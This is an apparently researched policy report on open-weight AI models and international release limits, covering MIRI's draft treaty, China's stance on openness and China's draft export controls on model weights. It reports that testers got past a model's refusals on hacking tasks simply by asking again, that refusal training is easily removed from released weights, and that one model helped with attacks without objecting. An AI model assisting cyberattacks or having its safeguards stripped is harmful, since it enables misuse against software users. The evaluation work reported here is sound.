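# How states that promote open AI models view international limits on releasing weights

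## What a limit on releasing weights would ask of a state

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and alter it by training it further. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, even if the training data and code stay private. Companies and institutes in China, the United States, France, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere publish open-weight models, and their governments promote the practice for differing reasons. Some proposals for governing advanced AI include a release ban, a rule against publishing the weights of models above a stated threshold. Such a ban would need the consent of these governments.

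The other way to offer a model is through an API (application programming interface). The weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. A company that sells API access can watch for misuse, close an account, strengthen its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, pass it on and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. Nobody can recall it, because that would require finding every copy.

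Some protection does remain after the weights are released, chiefly refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers hardly needed to with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

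AISI does not treat openness as a mistake, though. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to a supplier, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. No provider can change the model or withdraw it from users. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs direct access to weights.

### The case for an international ban

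The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, argues for international limits because it believes that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, threatens human survival. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI writes that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". This creates a coordination problem, because no state gains from machines that go rogue, but each fears falling behind its rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full draft behind that summary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

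Their argument is about training, but it also bears on releasing weights. They write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained." Once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments must control its use as well as its development, which takes more invasive measures. While one company holds the weights, controls on its use apply only to that company, but once the weights are published, they apply to everyone who owns enough chips to run the model. On this reasoning, a release ban acts at the last point when a rule can still bind a few parties instead of many.

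One need not share MIRI's forecast to accept that step. Scher and colleagues note that people who do not worry about an AI takeover may still want a halt because of biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. AISI, which calls for no ban, judges that publishing highly cyber-capable models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It is harder to settle how capable a model must be before its release is dangerous. Irreversibility is a serious problem only if the model can do serious harm, and below that level a ban would give up the benefits that AISI lists for little gain. Advocates and opponents of a ban can therefore agree that release is irreversible and still disagree about every model now awaiting release.

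### Weights in the published draft agreements

The MIRI draft contains no general ban on publishing weights. Its fifteen articles limit training instead, based on FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Signatories would forbid any run above 10^24 FLOP, require prior approval for runs above 10^22, and cap further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23.

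A signatory's companies could publish no new model above the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because training one would be illegal. This would have ruled out the best-known open-weight models of recent years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Below the ceiling, the articles let a company publish any model it trained with approval. For models already in circulation, Scher and colleagues concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them" and try only to stop large modifications.

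The draft would still allow small modifications to models. Without telling anyone, people could own sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and train with up to 10^22 FLOP. Those chips can perform that much computation in about a week. If refusal training is as easy to reverse as AISI finds, this is more than enough to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The draft would slow the growth of capability much more than it would slow the misuse of models that are already public.

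The proposed regime would ask a lot of states other than the United States and China. Those two would form the initial Executive Council, which alone could adopt amendments and whose members could each veto the technical body that runs the regime. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, including one in France, the UAE or India, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to move into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. A state that stayed out would face a presumption of denial when it tried to buy AI chips. A state that joined and later withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable the hardware. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow if the United States and China lead, but this is a judgement about influence, and they give no evidence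 from the states concerned. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, as do Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) in the conference version of the paper.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It, too, would work by limiting computing power. Its preamble does, however, name human misuse alongside uncontrolled systems as a source of global risk, and misuse is the danger most directly tied to open weights.

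Scher and colleagues make their most direct request about open weights in an appendix of steps that governments could take at once. They recommend that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights and for evaluations, both related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These standards would ask far less of a state than a halt would. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that states might prefer "to take smaller steps first", but advises against it on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. A release ban on its own would be one of those smaller steps.

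A release ban would also burden different parties than a training cap would. A training cap restricts every developer near the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), whether or not the developer publishes anything. A release ban would barely hurt a company that sells API access. It would mainly burden developers and governments whose plans depend on publication, and it would also give an advantage to any producer outside the ban. In one technical respect, a release ban is easier to write. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability than FLOP (the computation used in training), but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A release ban applies after training, so it could base its threshold on tests of the finished model. This would avoid a known defect of FLOP limits. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation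 needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need to drop to about 10^23 two years later to cover the same capability.

### Four kinds of limit

Rules that restrict open weights can require quite different things of a government, though discussions often treat them as one. A national export control governs what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. Under the American concept of a "deemed export", a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person has exported it, even if both are in the same office. Posting weights on a public website makes them available to foreigners, so an export control that covers such posting works as a release ban on that country's companies. The government that imposed the control can also lift it alone. The United States stopped controlling cryptography exports under its arms regulations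 in 1996. China's draft export rules for model weights, which set their own thresholds, are also national export controls.

A national licensing rule is broader, because it requires permission to train, deploy or publish a model regardless of who receives it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes close to a precedent. It lets American agencies forbid an inventor to disclose, publish or even use an invention, and over the decades they have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. Scher and colleagues describe it as constitutionally unresolved whether the state may go further and treat privately created information as secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons data.

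A voluntary promise by a company binds only that company, which can withdraw it. The nearest scientific parallel is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to conduct certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. A promise also differs from a commercial choice. Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API that September. This shows an open developer may hold back its best model, but it does not commit Alibaba to withholding the next one.

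A binding treaty creates an obligation that other states can hold a government to through inspections, penalties or consequences for withdrawing. It normally works through national law. The United States passed an implementation act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A release treaty would therefore require each signatory to adopt something like an export control or a licensing rule. A government that already restricts its own companies has shown that it can and will do so for its own purposes, but not that it would let foreigners check or that it would keep the restriction when it became inconvenient.

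### Who publishes the strongest open models

The table lists leading open-weight models from China and the United States, newest first. The dates, training estimates and scores come from Epoch AI's data of May 2026, except the dates for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which come from AISI. The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. The number of parameters is roughly the number of weights.

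| Model | Developer | Release | Size | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | announced for end of July 2026 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June 2026 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | about April 2026 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 20 April 2026 | – | 151.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind, US | 2 April 2026 | 31 billion parameters | – |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | 11 February 2026 | – | 146.6 |
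| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 5 August 2025 | about 120 billion parameters; 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba, China | 25 July 2025 | 235 billion parameters; 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 145.8 |

France has a model developer, Mistral AI, and the United Arab Emirates has one, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. But the models that testers ranked first among open models on cyber ability in 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot.

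How far these models trail the closed ones depends on the measure. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the ECI, since January. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), two closed models released five months earlier, in November 2025. But the statistical interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Because that range also includes the score of GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, the average is much more reliable than any single comparison.

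AISI's estimate covers only cyber ability. Its testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

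Later results suggest that they had not done so quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks without objection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October 2026 estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cyber. General estimates such as Epoch's four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor service from the companies that host open models may inflate the private figure.

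The lag between closed and open models affects how soon a treaty limit would constrain open developers. If states set the limit at the ability of the best closed model on the day they signed, and the lag held, open developers would reach it within roughly four to seven months, perhaps longer. A government that signed would therefore be agreeing to restrain its own companies' next models or the ones after. China's decision matters most, because its companies publish the strongest open models, but the United States, France, the Gulf states and India each have reasons for wanting weights to stay available. The question is which of these governments would sign which kind of limit, at what threshold, and with whose inspectors.

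## China's case for open models

Chinese leaders defend open models as part of a wider argument about which countries will share in the benefits of AI. President Xi Jinping made that argument at length on 17 July 2026 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. Only one sentence of his speech deals with open source, and other parts could justify restrictions, but much of the coverage abroad took the speech as a promise to keep Chinese models open.

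### Xi's four points

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, first called AI a new engine of world growth and urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that every industry could benefit. He then said AI should remain "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and that governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to prevent abuse. He also urged countries to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads this as a dig at the United States.

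Third, Xi asked that AI not erode the diversity of the world's civilisations. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says policymakers in Washington tend to ignore such language, while people in many small countries think the danger is real. Open weights suit this aim because a government can retrain a downloaded model in its own languages, though Xi did not make that connection. Fourth, on governance, Xi wanted an important role for the United Nations, a "consensus-based global governance framework", and help for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice". Sheehan thinks that phrase echoes the official history of China's humiliation by foreign powers after it missed the industrial revolution.

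Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, then said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. Sheehan takes the saying as a hint that the present plan could change if the technology does, but admits he may be over-reading it. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. "Loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including loss of the state's own control over technology, so the remark does not show that Xi shares the fear of superintelligence behind MIRI's draft treaty. It does fit a change in his tone, as nine days earlier he had told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword",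 according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

### What officials mean by open source

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, trace China's official support for open source to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The government wanted companies, universities and state bodies to pool their data, infrastructure and talent for national development. The five-year plan of 2021 made it a priority for institutions to publish their code. The 2025 "AI+" policy, on spreading AI through the economy, encouraged academic organisations to weigh open-source contributions alongside publications when judging performance.

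Two documents addressed to foreigners extend the idea. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 has a single line encouraging open-source AI, very similar to the one Xi spoke three years later. The plan that China released at the 2025 conference opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Meinhardt and colleagues find that both documents promote open source and shared development across borders, and emphasize "equal rights to develop and use AI". The claim to equal rights makes a release ban harder for China to accept than commercial interest alone would, because a ban would remove the strongest open models from what China calls a public good.

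Analysts disagree about how much the slogan "open source and openness" promises. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that Xi did not specifically endorse open models. The four-character phrase he used dates from 2017 and has since covered data sets, cloud computing and even chip design. On that reading, Beijing could withdraw its models without breaking its promise. Sheehan calls the same line a clear and direct endorsement of open source, though one that merely restates existing policy, and he had expected a stronger one if Beijing were fully committed. At the same meeting, Ke Jixin, vice-minister of industry and information technology, said that China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). This commitment to models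 weakens the broadest reading of the slogan, but it does not extend to the best models, since a model can perform well and still be a generation behind the one its developer keeps private.

### Why a country short of chips gives its models away

China's strategic case for open models begins with a shortage of computing power. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had five percent of American computing power and was two years behind as a result (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). In tests, released Chinese models trail American ones by months, so the shortage has set China back less than Liang's figure suggests. Chinese companies also spend less on AI. The four largest American technology companies spent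 at least $350 billion on it in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion.

A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. A company that sells API access must therefore own or rent enough chips for all its customers. If it publishes the weights, the customers supply the chips. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that limited access to semiconductors makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve their users while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets such a company reach far more people than it could serve itself.

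Openness also helps with trust. A foreign business that downloads a model need not send its data to a server in China. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in an interview that Americans "just don't accept your API", so his company had to release its models openly to enter that market. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 and became famous, which showed them that a company could publish a model and still earn money from API access and partnerships.

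Once many people use a model, some of them improve it by adapting it to new languages and tasks, finding faults and writing software around it, at no cost to the developer. Chinese companies have made this easier by loosening their licences. Alibaba limited the largest version of its Qwen2.5 model to research in 2024, but it released Qwen3 in 2025 on terms that allow almost any use. Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can then tune their hardware to the model. Liang says that this is eroding Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software most AI developers rely on, although he says it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one of Nvidia's.

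In the last step of the case, Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and his co-author Xu Lei argue that countries which adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. This step is the weakest, because users can retrain a downloaded model and ignore the developer's preferences, and that freedom is what attracted them in the first place. Influence is more likely to come from services sold with the model. Meinhardt and colleagues point to Huawei, which sells DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. Customers there depend on Huawei's cloud even though the weights are free.

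The government did not plan all of this. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before it became well known, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe the state's contribution as mostly indirect, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure. There is also disagreement within companies. Technicians at Moonshot told a visitor who wrote for The Strategist that their researchers favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the larger revenue of closed models. The state has largely endorsed a practice that suits companies with few chips and paying customers, and it may suit them less as they gain more of both.

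### How many people use the models

The best public counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers post open models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Of the new modified models posted in September 2025, 63 percent were based on a Chinese model. Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on the site, from a March 2026 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

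These numbers measure copying and modification. Nobody can say how many of the copies are put to useful work because, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, no central source records what people do with an open model on their own machines. Still, modifying a model takes effort, so the 63 percent is better evidence of real interest than the download share. Governments have made commitments too. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen.

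### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding members. Chinese state media describe it as an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that promotes global AI governance, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Xi had called for it a year earlier and presented it as an answer to the Global South. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials took pains to say it would support the UN, not replace it.

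Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the development lender that Beijing founded about a decade earlier, with access to models taking the place of loans as the benefit of membership. The comparison is only partly right, because anyone can already download Qwen or DeepSeek without joining anything. WAICO could, however, help its members use the models. Xi's pledges on the occasion were of that kind: 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If the 5,000 places mean 5,000 people, as Sheehan reads the Chinese text, that is about a thousand people a year from the whole developing world.

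Xi did not mention any power to set limits on models, inspect developers or settle disputes, so WAICO as he described it could not administer a release ban. Its reach is also uncertain. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies, which had little success, but she will not believe it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins. Sheehan suspects that, because of the economic downturn and shrinking government revenue, China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

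### Equal rights, blockades and binding rules

China's diplomats argue for rules that every country helps to write. Xi cited a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China had promoted and the UN had adopted by consensus. He said he wanted a global framework completed early so that AI could better benefit humanity, but he did not say whether it would be binding. China's internet regulator included a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in a new initiative on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which suggests that each state should choose its own way of regulating.

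The same statements also complain about blockades. In the 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". State media now write of an American attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain", according to Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. Beijing offers open models as the alternative. When American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry denied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that Chinese companies had built models by distilling American ones (training one model on the outputs of another). It added that developers in both countries widely use the technique.

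China could easily attack a release ban because it would spare companies that sell access, most of them American, and leave the rest of the world dependent on their permission. That fear has some basis. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all users. Z.ai released a large open model a day later. Chinese officials could say, with some justice, that a ban on publishing weights would have left foreign users with nothing comparable.

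Other parts of Xi's speech would support a ban. He asked governments to prevent malicious use, and models with published weights are the hardest to protect against it. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues that Chinese leaders take safety more seriously now that their companies are approaching the frontier, partly because they need to do so to claim global leadership credibly. She sees a possible opening for talks with Washington but leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Beijing could defend a limit without contradicting the speech if China had helped to write it, it also applied to closed models, and it kept some access for poorer countries. A limit on published weights alone would be much harder for Beijing to defend.

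### How firm the commitment is

Webster, who also co-wrote the Stanford study with Meinhardt and Nong, thinks it a mistake to conclude that Xi has decided in favour of openness. He notes that Chinese leaders have said since 2014 that the state places "equal emphasis on development and security", and that they wrote this principle into their regulation of generative AI. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both openness, which falls under development, and control, which falls under security, and has not yet decided how to balance them. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

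Webster doubts that dissidents using open models trouble the party much, even though the government cannot monitor those models. Users in China must pass several identity checks to reach large audiences online, the models have some political discipline trained into them, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He also argues that because China is slightly behind, officials in Beijing may have time to block a similar Chinese release if American systems cause unexpected trouble. That reasoning would fail if a Chinese company took the lead.

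Some Chinese scholars go further and treat open weights as a security measure. They argue that even a domestic closed model leaves a ministry dependent on an owner who can cut off service. Cheung and Wang conclude that the government, the banks and the army can run a model offline on classified data only if they have the weights, and that openness therefore fits Beijing's security priorities. But a Chinese ministry does not need the weights to be published, because it could obtain them privately from a Chinese developer, even under a release ban. The security argument explains why foreign governments want open weights from China much better than it explains why China should publish them.

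The strongest evidence against a fixed commitment came ten days before Xi spoke. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of them said that the discussion covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and the sources did not know when or whether they would take effect. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times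 report that the consultations were still going on four days after the speech, and they led to draft export controls in October 2026.

Legal scholars had already proposed a way to combine the two aims. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file a notice for basic open-source technology, face security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapon components or find flaws in computer systems. This is close to a ban on releasing models above a capability threshold. It would face a problem that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington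 think tank, raised in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026): without reliable tests of dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and a model that wrongly passes will spread worldwide.

Companies have some freedom too. The chair's statement from the July conference calls an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive development but also asks governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.7, then announced two days after Xi's speech that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributes the reversal to the speech, which is plausible but unproven. Alibaba also had commercial reasons, and Webster reports that it now seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that host the model.

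Whether China needs a treaty depends on why the ministry wants controls. Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities are deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software, and Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) infers that Beijing wants a power like the one the American government uses over such models. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the discussion reflects concern about how AI systems behave or about leaks of know-how. The reported agenda includes penalties for theft and limits on who may fund startups, which suggests the concern is more about know-how. China needs no treaty for that, because its own export law can keep weights in the country.

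## China's draft export controls on model weights

China controls technology exports through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to the list. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including the weights of the largest Chinese models, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. A commerce ministry spokesperson answered questions about the proposal the same day, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the text as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

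The spokesperson described the revision as routine, one of several since 2001, and said it targeted no particular country. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that it was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China holds a growing lead.

### The duty already in force

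Announcement 48 contains a proposed longer catalogue and an order that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and it must also register exports already under way. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Akin, lists the events that require registration: a transfer of ownership to an entity outside China, permission for such an entity to use technology held in China, a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands, and anything else the ministry later specifies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights as an example of permission to use technology. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. According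 to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), they then file the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value.

Registration is not a licence, and the ministry named no grounds for refusing a registration in its answers. It said it wanted to gauge demand for exporting these technologies and guard against potential risks. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and infers that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open release, which has no buyer and so no contract to file.

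The third trigger, a change of control, follows from a recent dispute. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would in future need an export licence, and the company would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even if it moved abroad.

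The ministries took comments on the catalogue until 15 November. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal posted analyses within five days of that deadline that still describe a draft, but both worked from the October texts, so they are weak evidence that no final version followed. The tests and exemptions described below are therefore proposals, which officials could still have altered. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, quoted in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a Taiwanese news report, compared the October text with a version from some months earlier and found that officials had updated the technical criteria as the industry developed and had adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

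### Which large models the draft would cover

Besides weights, the main entry on large models covers key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for making models more efficient to train and run, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A company that sent a foreign partner only its training methods would still need a licence. The entry applies to any model that passes one of three tests.

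One test is training computation of at least 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. ChinaTalk traces this threshold to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and notes that California's AI law SB 53 also uses it. An American export rule of January 2025 used it too. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), that rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the threshold but exempted open-weight models. The United States rescinded it in May 2025. The threshold would at first have affected no Chinese developers. ChinaTalk, relying on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 20 October 2026, a fifth of the threshold.

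The second test is a size of at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above it: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. These models meet the size test but not the computation test because many Chinese companies use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any given piece of text. Such a model can have many parameters and still need modest computation to train, which suits a company short of chips. Developers are building larger models, though they could design one to fall just under two trillion. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan all have models near or above one trillion, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion.

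The last test is whether a model has reached a "global leading level", which the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten at the time of export. Rankings may come from mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms, Chinese or foreign, and may be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, number of user calls, safety performance, training efficiency "or others". The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that such bodies often disagree. A top-ten place in a single ranking might be enough. On paper, this is the broadest of the tests and the hardest for a company to apply to itself.

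A relative test has one advantage for anyone drafting international limits: a top-ten rule moves with the field and needs no revision, while a fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. But a relative test tracks competition rather than danger. A model that could help with a serious attack would escape the test once ten others overtook it, even though it would be no less able to help. A cheap and harmless model could qualify because many people use it. Read literally, the rule would even control a model for ranking among the world's safest. None of the three tests measures the harm a model could do.

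### What the draft would prohibit

The draft addresses danger separately, in its prohibited category, which contains six of the 23 AI entries. One covers AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it and varies it to evade detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry says it fears that "non-state actors" or hostile organisations might obtain such tools and harm both China and humanity.

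A neighbouring entry, on AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, is restricted rather than prohibited. Jincheng Tongda & Neal links the difference to the use of such tools by defenders as well as attackers. The distinction is workable for a purpose-built hacking program but much harder to apply to a general model, which may write malware as one skill among thousands. Kimi K3, which helped British and American testers with attacks on a browser without refusing, is an awkward case. The firm thinks the category may depend on whether a system is designed solely or mainly for a sensitive use. If so, a general model would escape the prohibition however good it was at attacking. If ability alone decides, the prohibition could reach the best open models, and the automatic licence discussed below would not help them. The ministry's answers do not settle which test applies.

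The draft also prohibits exporting models that companies offer as a service after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", the next class down, are restricted whatever their size. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data. To qualify, the company must also show that the data did not substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned, that the company has taken the necessary safeguards, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its output. The draft also exempts important data that is lawfully available to the public.

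These entries treat a model as something that may contain its training data. On Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading, a company that keeps every original file in China could still export a controlled technology by sending the weights abroad. For open developers, these entries may matter more than the size test in the long run, because they can cover a model of any size and outsiders can rarely tell what data a company trained on.

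The remaining AI prohibitions include high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and certain tools for checking whether media are authentic.

### How the draft treats open source

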